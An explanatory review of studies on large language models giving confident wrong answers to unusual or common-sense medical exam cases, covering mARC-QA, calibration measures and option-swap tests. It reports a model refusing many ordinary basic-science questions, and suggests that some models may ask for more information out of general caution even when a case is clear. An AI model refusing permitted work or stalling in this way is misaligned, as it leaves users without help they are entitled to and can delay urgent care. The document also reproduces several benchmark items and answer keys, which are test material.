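# Confident wrong answers from large language models on unusual and common-sense medical cases

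## Medical exam scores, edge cases and the measurement of confidence

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use them to answer questions, including medical ones. The best LLMs score near the maximum on medical licensing exams, but some have given wrong answers, with no sign of doubt, to cases that had one unusual feature or required common sense. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested models available in December 2024 on a case about blood pressure in an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed rechecking the pressure on the patient's forehead with a specialized cuff that does not exist.

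### What licensing exams test

Most exam questions of this kind are clinical vignettes, which are short written patient cases followed by a question about diagnosis or management. In one, a 57-year-old man has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months. His forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak, his leg is stiff and its reflexes are abnormal, and some of his relatives have had muscle or joint trouble. From a list of gene variants, mutations and a viral infection, the examinee has to pick the item most likely associated with the cause. The examinee must first recognize that the mix of wasting and stiffness points to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and then that the family history points to a mutation in the SOD1 gene, which causes some inherited ALS.

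The question comes from MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues assembled from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). In later studies, "MedQA" usually refers to the American part, which has 12,723 questions, including a test set of 1,273. The team sampled 100 American questions and found that 98 described a patient and two asked only for a fact. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The best program the team tried scored 36.7%.

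GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023. In September 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on the test set, and Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first with 94.7%, against 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. In July 2026 Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, reported 96.6% for Claude Fable 5 on the questions it answered (it refused a good many, of which more below) and 96.0% for GPT-5. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, had o1 in first place among 95 models on April 16, 2026, with 96.52%, so the model that came up with the forehead cuff also tops a list for the standard exam. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores have bunched at the top. (It also ran versions with racial stereotypes written into the cases, and does not explain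 how the headline figure treats them.)

The Japanese national exam gives a cleaner result, because part of it was new to the models. For *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams between August 8 and 20, 2025. Grok-4 answered 95.6% correctly, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1%, GPT-5 96.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.2%. The Japanese health ministry released the 2025 questions and answers in late April of that year, after the training data of all four models ended. No model did significantly worse on that exam than on the 2019 one, so memorized answers can't explain the scores. The models scored around 290 out of 300 on the larger section of the 2025 exam, where a preparatory school put the student average at about 230. A physician and a medical student reviewed the remaining errors. Most of those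 they could classify came from misreading images or selecting too many options, but 15 came from choosing the wrong next step in a complicated case.

All four are reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Users of earlier models had to request these steps in the prompt. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on a suite of medical tests and found that the reasoning version of a model usually beat the plain version, except in the Ministral family. Reasoning models also tended to write more on the questions they got wrong. Warner and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of those questions, since giving the same model a larger reasoning budget raised its overall scores.

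Some of a 95% score reflects the list of options rather than clinical ability. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options from twelve models, mean accuracy on three exam collections fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. This drop probably overstates the models' weakness, because many exam questions end with "which of the following" and have several good answers without the list. A free-text reply to the ALS question might sensibly name a different gene, and a grader using "mutation in SOD1" as the answer key would mark it wrong. But a fall of 31 points seems too large for ambiguity to explain entirely.

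Memorization seems to matter less. Qwen 3.7 Plus could reconstruct 26.8% of the hidden questions from the answer options alone, which suggests that many of them were in its training data. Across the twelve models, accuracy was 88.4% on questions a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Some of that gap may exist only because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct.

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical collections and found that only 32.8% needed complex reasoning. The classifier agreed with experts 81% of the time, so the figure is rough. The result is compatible with the 98 patient cases out of 100 in MedQA, because a long patient story can end in a question that needs only a remembered fact.

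### Edge cases, common sense and missing knowledge

An edge case is a case with a rare or odd feature that makes the usual answer wrong. Common-sense medical reasoning is inference from facts any medical graduate takes for granted, such as that a patient without a brain cannot bleed into it. A single question often involves both, with a rare feature and a trivial fact needed to deal with it. Kim and colleagues wrote 100 questions largely on this pattern because they expected such reasoning to be scarce in medical texts and exam collections. The models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged 0.784 on MedQA and 0.368 on the 100 questions. Those averages include many small models, so they are weak evidence of how the best ones perform.

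A model can get an edge case wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. Medical educators have long separated the two. In Miller's pyramid, a scheme from 1990, the bottom level is "knows" (recalling facts) and the next is "knows how" (applying them to a problem). Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to LLMs in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) makes a similar distinction within MedQA, counting questions from Step 1 of the American exam, which is mostly basic science, as tests of recall, and questions from Steps 2 and 3 as tests of clinical reasoning. This classification is coarse because it sorts questions by exam stage rather than individually.

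Letting a model look things up in a textbook can supply a missing fact, but it helps much less when the model already has the fact and fails to apply it.

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out missing knowledge by limiting their questions to what medical schools teach early and widely. They kept a question only if most of a panel of three physicians thought it reasonable for a medical graduate. This helps, but the panel judged what is basic for people, and some facts are so obvious to people that hardly anyone writes them down. A program that learns from text may have seen very little about whether a cuff fits a forehead. This makes it hard to tell whether the o1 reply shows missing knowledge or poor reasoning. The reply follows a sensible routine (recheck a doubtful reading) where the routine makes no sense, which looks like a failure of reasoning, but it also contains a hallucination, a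 made-up statement that the model presents as fact. A cleaner test would first ask for the fact alone and then set the case, because a model that passes the first part and fails the second has a problem with reasoning.

### The Einstellung effect

Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to something like the Einstellung effect, which is sticking to a familiar method or answer when the problem at hand calls for another. The psychologist Abraham Luchins studied it in people in 1942 with puzzles about water jars. The solver has three jars of known size and as much water as needed, and must measure out a set amount. Say the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 once and then pour off 3 twice:

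$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

The same recipe solves several more puzzles. The next one has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the recipe kept using it, while people without that practice usually saw the shorter solution.

Luchins also included a puzzle on which the recipe fails. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the recipe gives 42, while the answer is 28 − 3. Many practised solvers got stuck on this puzzle, which gave newcomers little trouble. It is the better model for a medical edge case because the habitual method gives a wrong answer rather than just taking longer.

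For an LLM, the counterpart of practice would be training text in which certain findings and diagnoses repeatedly appear together. This is plausible, but it is still an analogy. A model might give the same wrong answer out of something like habit, because it missed the odd detail, or because it treated the detail as a typing error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that although their physicians reviewed the content of the questions, nobody has yet validated the set as a measure of Einstellung.

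### Three readings of a model's confidence

A "confident wrong answer" can mean a wrong answer that the model gives with a high stated confidence, repeats across runs, or words without any doubt. Studies differ in which of these they measured, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to give a number, such as 90%, with its answer. This takes little extra computation and works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text, like the answer, and answers marked 90% may not be right nine times in ten.

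Sample consistency instead estimates a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and measuring how much its answers agree. Kim and colleagues used 15 runs and changed the patient's age by up to ten days each time, which alters the text slightly without changing the medical problem. In the basic version, confidence is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Another version uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers scatter. Suppose 8 runs choose A and 7 choose B on one question, while on another 8 choose A and the other 7 split 3, 2 and 2 among three other options. Agreement is 0.53 for both questions, but entropy is about 1.0 bit for the first and 1.7 for the second, so the entropy version assigns lower confidence to the second. Kim and colleagues preferred sample consistency because earlier medical research had found it a better guide than the confidence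 a model states or the probabilities it assigns to its own words.

The third measure of confidence is tone. "This is a subdural hematoma" and "a subdural hematoma is possible, but I would want a scan first" may lead to the same letter on an exam but affect a reader very differently. Tone is the hardest of the three measures to score, because someone has to decide which phrases count as doubt, but it is also the only one that ordinary users see without asking for it.

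Agreement across runs, stated confidence and tone can disagree because they have different sources. Agreement measures how stable an answer is. A model that has firmly learned a wrong association may give the same wrong answer in 15 runs out of 15, for a confidence of 1.00, and still state 70% when asked. Another model may spread its answers over four options but explain each in the same assured prose, perhaps because its developers trained it to sound clear and helpful. A user who asks only once will see one fluent answer and won't know that the model also gives others.

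Kim and colleagues ran models at a temperature of zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness from the output, so much of the variation had to come from the small changes in age. High agreement under those conditions is weaker evidence of confidence than the same agreement with more randomness. If the Einstellung account is right, errors on edge cases come from strong habits, which are stable, so sample consistency would be highest for some of the answers that most need a second look.

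### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If only half of them are, it is overconfident. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole range of confidence.

Calibration alone isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, and gives no help in telling its good answers from its bad ones. The Brier score takes in more. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome,

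$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

Suppose 13 of 15 runs agree on an answer, giving a confidence of 13/15, or 0.87. If the answer is wrong, the squared gap is 0.87², or about 0.75. If it is right, the squared gap is 0.13², or about 0.02. The Brier score averages these squared gaps over all the questions, so a model that shows this confidence on every question and gets half of them right scores about 0.38. Reporting 0.5 every time would give a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.25, regardless of accuracy.

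The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, which makes comparisons between tests tricky. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 87% of the time at a confidence of 0.87 scores about 0.11, while a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time at a confidence of 0.5 scores a worse 0.25. When a model's Brier score worsens on a harder set of questions, some of the change may therefore reflect more wrong answers. Finding out whether calibration also got worse requires looking at confidence and accuracy separately.

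The main practical use of such a measure is deferral, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a clinician when confidence is low. If a hospital sent every answer scoring below 0.8 to a physician, the wrong answer that the model gave in 13 of 15 runs would score above the threshold and not be sent.

Deferral is also different from refusal. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the MedQA questions in the test by Okonkwo and colleagues, and counting those refusals as errors lowers its score from 96.6% to 79.7%. Of the 258 questions it missed under that scoring, 215 were ones that GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models had all answered correctly. It refused mostly basic-science questions, and its refusals had little relation to difficulty, so they would be a poor guide to which cases need a physician.

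## Questions written to make the familiar answer wrong

The forehead cuff comes from mARC-QA (Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), a set of 100 questions that Kim and colleagues wrote to provoke the Einstellung effect. The name echoes the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet that even children may solve but that were hard for LLMs. The group has tested two generations of models on its medical questions. In the first round, published in November 2025, every model scored well below a small group of physicians. In the second, published in January 2026, the best models roughly matched the physicians. The improvement is probably real, but the test is small and there are still several possible explanations for the improvement.

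### How the questions work

The questions resemble those on the US medical licensing exam. Most have five options and a few have up to seven, so random guessing would score about 20%. They cover subjects including neurology, obstetrics and emergency medicine. Kim and colleagues built each question around at least one of three techniques.

Some questions combine a strong cue with a fact that rules out the answer it suggests. For example, medical texts often mention blood thinners and brain bleeds together, so a drowsy patient on blood thinners suggests a brain bleed. The question then adds a detail that makes a brain bleed impossible.

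Another kind of question gives a number at or just past a familiar cutoff, in a context where the cutoff should be different. A low blood pressure that would call for treatment in most people may be close to normal for someone whose pressure is always low. The examinee has to judge the number against the patient's own baseline, which often means holding off treatment.

The remaining device, used in 53 of the 100 questions, is an option to seek more information. The case makes a diagnosis or treatment look plausible but leaves out something that would justify it, such as part of the patient's history or a simple examination. Ordinary exam collections seldom test whether an examinee notices when information is insufficient, and Kim and colleagues expected models to act before they had enough.

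### Three items and the replies they drew

The group's main example is a 40-year-old man with an invented disorder called Nobrain syndrome. He has no brain or brainstem, no eyes and no limbs. He is lethargic, is on life support, and takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. His EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The answer choices are to order a CT scan to rule out a bleed inside the skull, order an MRI to rule out a stroke, repeat the EEG, obtain more history, or give plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin.

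In the report on the second round, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, set out the intended reasoning as a formal deduction. In plain words it runs:

1. Anyone who has a brain bleed has a brain.
2. Anyone with anencephaly (here, the complete absence of a brain) has no brain.
3. This patient has anencephaly.
4. So he has no brain (from 2 and 3).
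5. So he has no brain bleed (from 1 and 4).

The first two lines are background knowledge, which Shidara and colleagues write as

$$\text{BrainBleed}(x) \rightarrow \text{BrainPresent}(x), \qquad \text{Anencephaly}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{BrainPresent}(x)$$

The deduction conflicts with the rule of thumb that a patient on blood thinners who becomes drowsy may be bleeding into the brain. The deduction should take precedence because its two premises, unlike a rule of thumb, have no exceptions. GPT-4o still chose the plasma and vitamin K, explaining that the lethargy and the abnormal EEG might be signs of a bleed inside the skull.

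The deduction removes the reason for the CT scan, and similar steps remove the reasons for the MRI and the repeat EEG, but this isn't enough to reach the official answer, which is to obtain more history. Plasma and vitamin K are harder to dismiss, because a patient on two such drugs could be bleeding somewhere else. Nothing in the case suggests that he is, so more history is still the best choice, but only by elimination. The case is also incoherent, which may matter. A person without a brainstem can't be lethargic in any ordinary sense, so the examinee has to accept that impossibility while reasoning strictly about another.

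The forehead question is about a four-year-old boy with broken legs after a car crash. He was born without a left arm and lost part of his right arm, below the elbow, a month ago. An experienced nurse measured his blood pressure on the right arm as 55/30, which is dangerously low. He is in distress and his mouth is dry. The correct choice is to start intravenous fluids. The other options are an electric shock to reset the heart's rhythm, a repeat measurement on the forehead, a cast for a broken arm, and sending him home.

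o1's output described the blood pressure reading as almost certainly unreliable because the boy had no limb that a standard cuff would fit, and gave getting an accurate reading as the first step. It then suggested measuring at the forehead with a cuff that does not exist. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake, and Kim and colleagues found the same false claim about forehead measurement in its written reasoning.

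An earlier problem in o1's reply is that the nurse's reading may have been sound. A cuff normally goes around the upper arm, which an amputation below the elbow leaves in place. Kim and colleagues also treat the reading as doubtful. Their answer holds because the boy needs fluids whether or not the number is exact, though a trauma team would probably give them faster than the "maintenance" rate in the answer key.

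In the third example, a man who has spent his whole life on a space station appears to be asleep. His pulse is 40, and his blood pressure is 75/59, down from his usual 90/60 or so. The right answer is to try to wake him. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and rejected waking him because this might not address the low pressure and slow pulse. The upper number is about 15 below his usual reading and the lower one about 1 below, which is much less alarming than 75/59 would be in most adults.

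In two of the three replies, the model clearly did not overlook the odd detail, which the previous section raised as a possible reason models fail on such cases. The o1 reply begins by restating the missing arm and the amputation. GPT-4o mentioned the man's low baseline but used it to argue that he might be in shock, although a low baseline makes shock less likely. Only the reply about the man without a brain could reflect a missed detail, since it refers to "the patient's condition" without saying what the condition is. None of the three replies expresses doubt about the option it picks, but neither round scored tone, so they don't show how common such confident wording is.

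### The first round

Kim and colleagues first showed each model worked examples from a general collection of academic exam questions and had it reason step by step before answering. They ran each model 15 times and averaged the results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, significantly more than any model. Most of the other models scored below 50%, and several did no better than guessing.

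The stated cutoff for models was December 19, 2024, but it can't apply to the two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek released V3 a week after that date and R1 in January 2025, and neither appears in the preprint that Kim and colleagues posted in February 2025. The group must have added them before the journal version came out in November. All four leading models were old by then and are now obsolete.

The lowest scores are probably a poor measure of reasoning. Medalpaca and two versions of Meditron, models trained specifically on medical text, scored near 0%. Guessing would score about 20%, which suggests that these models often failed to give a usable answer. Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores to tangential reasoning. In their own test suite, Warner and colleagues found that small models and medically trained ones were especially likely to ignore formatting instructions, and that strict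 grading then marked some correct answers as wrong.

The first round also gives little evidence that reasoning training solves the problem. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason at length, and R1 scored two points higher than V3. The other reasoning model near the top, o1, scored slightly below Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model.

The worked examples may have put the models at a slight disadvantage. Reading several conventional exam questions with conventional solutions gave them a little of the kind of practice that misled Luchins's solvers, while the physicians had no such practice. The effect may be negligible, but it would be easy to test by running the questions without examples.

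The physicians' average score of 66% is the least reliable figure in the study. It comes from five physicians (three internists, a pediatrician and a neurologist), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 75%. They took the test online with a two-hour limit, or 72 seconds per question, and Kim and colleagues say that the score reflects differences in effort as well as in reasoning ability. The score is also low for questions that a medical graduate should be able to answer. Either the questions also mislead physicians, as the Einstellung account predicts, or some of the physicians had good reasons to disagree with the answer key.

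### The second round

Shidara and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the first study, gave the same 100 questions to newer models and compared them with the same physician average of 66%. The models include GPT-5.1, so they must have finished the tests in late 2025 or early January 2026. They ran every reasoning model at its highest effort setting. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 75%, but neither its score nor those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians' average. Models without reasoning training still did poorly.

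Within about a year, the best score rose from 52% to 75%. All four models that matched the physicians are reasoning models, which seems to favor reasoning training, but they also differ from the first-round models in size, training data and much else. R1 and o1 had reasoning training too. Shidara and colleagues credit only "strong" reasoning models, and the results seem to support no broader claim.

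With only five physicians, the finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence. The test could not distinguish a model that was nine points better from one that was equally good, and it might have missed a model that was somewhat worse. The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. At least three of the five physicians were right on 80 of the 100 questions, so a simple vote among them would have scored at least 80%, higher than any model's average.

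The published interval for Claude Opus 4.1, 73.8% to 76.3%, is also too narrow to rely on, because it seems to reflect only the variation between runs. If the 100 questions are a sample of all the questions one could write in this style, the uncertainty is about eight or nine percentage points in each direction.

The latest models known to have been tested on mARC-QA are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Warner and colleagues included in their suite in May 2026. They discuss only the average for all their models on these questions, not the scores of these two. No score is known for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which did very well on the licensing exam questions. mARC-QA therefore provides no evidence on whether today's best models still fail at this kind of question.

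### The 20 questions most physicians missed

Both papers include a separate analysis of the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. The physicians' accuracy was 36% on these and 73% on the other 80. Kim and colleagues wanted to check whether the questions were flawed, while Shidara and colleagues wanted to know whether models could correctly answer questions that mislead people.

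Both teams used the number of correct answers in a model's 15 runs to compute a 90% confidence interval for its chance of answering a question correctly. They called the model "confidently incorrect" ("decisively wrong" in the second paper) if the whole interval was below one half. This means at most 4 of the 15 answers were correct, because 4 correct answers give an upper limit of 0.48 and 5 give 0.54. By the same reasoning, "confidently correct" requires at least 11 correct answers.

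DeepSeek-R1, the best model of the first round, was confidently correct on 9 of the 20 questions, confidently incorrect on 8 and in between on 3. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of the second round, was confidently correct on 11 and in between on 4, but still confidently incorrect on 5, a quarter of the questions. That is only three fewer than R1, and the confidence intervals for the share of confidently incorrect answers (20% to 65% for R1, 10% to 45% for Claude) overlap widely. The top five models of the second round were confidently correct on 11 to 14 of the 20. Grok 4 Fast did better than Claude on these questions, though worse on the full set.

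The label "confidently incorrect" can mislead readers, because it requires the right answer to be rare but doesn't require the model to settle on one wrong answer. For example, a model that picks the right option 4 times out of 15, two wrong options 4 times each and another wrong option 3 times counts as confidently incorrect. Yet no answer has an agreement above 4/15, or 0.27, so a system that sent doubtful answers to a physician would easily catch it. The models may well have repeated the same wrong option on many of the 8 and 5 questions, but neither paper reports how often this happened. The safe reading is only that the models were reliably wrong on them.

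Shidara and colleagues conclude that the leading models may be less susceptible than people to the Einstellung effect, since they often succeeded where physicians were most susceptible. The trouble with this is that chance alone could have produced the 20 questions. Suppose that all 100 questions were equally hard and that each physician had a 66% chance of getting any one of them right. The probability that at least three of five would miss a given question is

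$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.34)^k(0.66)^{5-k}\approx 0.22$$

About 22 questions would then fall into the "missed" group through bad luck, and the physicians' accuracy on them would be about 35%. The real figures are 20 questions and 36%. The results therefore give no good reason to think that physicians are especially prone to fixation on these 20 questions, and a new group of five would probably do much better on them. Five physicians are too few, however, to tell whether all the questions were equally hard.

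DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20 questions and 52% on the whole set, so the ones that most physicians missed were no harder for it than the rest. Almost any competent examinee would beat physicians on questions selected for the physicians' mistakes. Kim and colleagues read the model's explanations on the nine questions where it beat the physicians, and found that it seemed to respect the constraints in the case where most of the physicians had not. Those explanations are better evidence of flexible reasoning than the number of wins, although the people who read them had also written the questions.

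Kim and colleagues argue that ambiguous questions would have left R1 wavering, whereas it was usually decisive one way or the other. This is evidence against ambiguity, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong, a model that reliably found the true answer would appear confidently incorrect, and most physicians would seem to have missed the question too. Eight questions fit that description. Kim and colleagues inspected them and found no systematic flaws. Physicians who didn't help write the questions could settle the matter by answering those eight without seeing the key.

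### What the agreement figures measure

Both papers estimate a model's confidence by how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. By this measure, the four leading models were overconfident in the first round. Smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were less accurate and even more overconfident. Kim and colleagues also tried 254 ordinary clinical knowledge questions, where accuracy and Brier scores were much better.

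Part of this overconfidence may come from running models at zero temperature where possible and changing only the patient's age. A model whose answer never changes under those conditions has an agreement of 1.00 on every question. If it gets half of them right, its Brier score is 0.50, which looks very poor. But the score would be the same whether the model put 99% or 51% of its probability on the chosen option, because at zero temperature it gives the likelier answer in both cases.

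Shidara and colleagues found that newer and larger reasoning models were better calibrated, though some overconfidence remained, especially in smaller models. They consider the agreement figures good enough to help decide which answers a clinician should check. They may be right, but temperature complicates the comparison with older models. Many reasoning models don't let users set it, so the newer models probably ran with more randomness than the older ones. More randomness lowers agreement, particularly on questions where no answer is much more likely than the others, which can look like better calibration. Higher accuracy also improves the Brier score. Separating these effects would require running old and new models at the same temperature and comparing their accuracy at each level of agreement.

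Shuffling the answer options can make a model's scores vary more between runs. Sophont, the company behind the suite of Warner and colleagues, reported a separate experiment in *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, which describes an early version of the suite. The team ran the 100 questions three times, once with the answer options in their original order and twice with the options shuffled. Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart. When the team repeated the test without shuffling, the gap was 2 points. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 5 points with shuffling and 3 without, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 5 with shuffling and 2 without.

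For Grok 4 at least, some answers depended on an option's position in the list, which has no medical meaning. Repeated runs that changed only the patient's age would have missed this instability and made the model look more consistent than it was. An 11-point swing is also larger than the 9-point gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and the physicians, so small differences between models on this test mean little unless the tester has shuffled the options.

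### Other explanations for the improvement

The questions were public before the second round. The February 2025 preprint included the three examples above, with correct answers and explanations, and linked to the full set. The user mkieffer has since posted another copy, *M-ARC*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, with the answer beside each question. A newer model could have been trained on the test.

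Two of the four models that matched the physicians had little chance of being trained on the published answers. The training data of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ended before late April 2025, as the study of the Japanese exam established, so it could include at most eleven weeks of material from after the preprint. A model that had memorized the answers should also have scored well above 75%. Exposure therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but it could account for a few points. It matters most for the printed examples. Shidara and colleagues show GPT-5.1 correctly rejecting the forehead measurement and treating the boy, but the solution to this question had been among the three easiest to find for most of a year.

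Kim and colleagues report that 53 questions offer the option to seek more information, but neither their paper nor the second one reports how often that option is correct. This frequency greatly affects how well a program could score by picking the option whenever it is available and otherwise guessing among five answers. If the option were always correct, the program would score about 62%, which is higher than any model in the first round and close to the physicians. If it were correct half the time, the program would score about 36%.

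Shidara and colleagues describe the top reasoning models as avoiding traps and choosing to seek more information. Those models may have detected that the case lacked necessary information. They may also have become more cautious in general, perhaps because their developers trained them to ask before acting. That caution would improve their scores on this test whether or not they understood the case, but it would delay treatment in an emergency where the information is already sufficient.

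The existing results could partly separate the two explanations. If the newer models improved just as much on the 47 questions without this option, caution can't be the main reason. A better test would also include ordinary versions of the same cases, where the familiar answer is correct and asking for more information is a mistake. MedEinst, a later set, similarly pairs each trap with an ordinary case.

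## Familiar questions with one decisive change

The mARC-QA questions have no ordinary versions for comparison, so a model that fails one may lack the medical knowledge it needs. Paired tests address this by presenting a case twice, with one thing changed the second time. If a model answers the original correctly but the edited version wrongly, it had the knowledge behind the original answer.

In July 2025 Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, described simple tests in which the physician Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered well-known puzzles and ethics cases and gave them to several commercial models. One was a riddle from the 1970s in which a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers changed the riddle to say outright that the surgeon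 was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. In a classic ethics case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers changed the case to say that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, because the text contains the right answer. The originals are so widely known that they correspond well to the practice puzzles in Luchins's experiment. But Mount Sinai gives examples rather than error rates, and the examples show only that some models of the time made such mistakes.

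Larger tests allow measurement, but their edits are less clear-cut. The edited version may need different knowledge or be a harder kind of task. A model may also have answered the original correctly by luck. A model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and after a lucky guess it will usually get the edited version wrong, whatever the edit was.

### Removing the right option

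In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the edited questions and confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, the group tested six models on the original and edited versions of those 68, asking for step-by-step reasoning each time.

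| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

(These figures follow the paper's table. Its text assigns the drops of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o differently.)

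Bedi and colleagues argue that the edit leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, so a model that reasons should score the same on both versions. They take the drops as a sign that models rely on pattern matching. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, which fits that interpretation, but R1's drop is only six questions. The published confidence intervals don't help much in judging these drops, because their endpoints are all multiples of 1/74 (2.70% is 2/74 and 18.92% is 14/74), which suggests they came from a set of 74 questions rather than 68.

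The edit weakens the inference because it changes the task as well as the options. In an ordinary exam question, the examinee picks the best of several answers. An examinee who can't recall the right treatment may still recognize it in the list, or pick it because the others look worse. Once the right treatment is removed, the examinee has to recall it unaided or find a good enough reason to reject every remaining option. Many wrong options in medicine are only second best, so it isn't obvious when to reject them all. The clinician excluded 32 of the 100 edited questions, which suggests that the edit often leaves another option defensible. Only one clinician made these decisions, and if some of the questions kept should have been excluded, the models lost points for reasonable answers.

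Recognition seems to account for much of the models' exam performance. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the answer options entirely, each of twelve models lost between 24 and 40 points. The four models without reasoning training in the table above lost between 26 and 38. The models and questions differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the same weakness could explain both drops. One could call it pattern matching, though people often pass multiple-choice exams the same way. No clinicians took the edited test, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost.

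Another problem is that "None of the other answers" is correct every time it appears. A model that always chose it would score 100% on the edited set, and one that always avoided it, perhaps because it is rarely right in real exams, would score zero. Adding a few questions where this option is wrong because the right answer is also listed would show how much a model's general tendency to choose or avoid it affects the score.

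*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the swap on a much larger scale, testing 15 open models on 1,200 questions from each of three collections, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 400 from each. On MedQA questions with four wrong options, replacing the right answer with "None of the Above" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.5% to 51.0%. This 34.5-point fall is very close to the one in the smaller study. GPT-5.2 fell 25.5 points, from 90.5% to 65.0%. The effect is therefore real, and it is smaller but still present in the newer model.

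Guo and colleagues also varied the number of wrong options, which helps to explain the effect.

| Wrong options | GPT-5.2, right answer listed | GPT-5.2, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 65.0% |

With a single wrong option, GPT-5.2 rejected it 92% of the time. If it rejected each wrong option with that probability, independently of the others, it would reject all four in

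$$0.92^4 \approx 0.72$$

of cases, compared with the actual 65%. Most of the decline could therefore come from the number of chances to make a mistake. Guo and colleagues describe models as increasingly avoiding abstention as options accumulate, but an examinee with a small, constant chance of accepting any given wrong answer would show much the same pattern.

The wording of the option matters too. On difficult cases from the *JAMA* medical journals, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time when the right answer was missing. When that option was replaced, it chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%. A model that had ruled out the other options might reasonably not choose "I don't know". But the rate depends too much on the label to be a clean measure of clinical reasoning.

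The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, show why a test needs to control for a general tendency to choose "None of the Above". On MedQA, the model chose that option in 65.0% of the cases where it was right, exactly as often as GPT-5.2, but it chose the correct answer in only 56.8% of cases when that answer was listed. Its 65.0% probably reflects a tendency to choose the option rather than better judgment. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all their models, but in their table its rate is tied for the highest on MedQA and is the highest on the *JAMA* cases.

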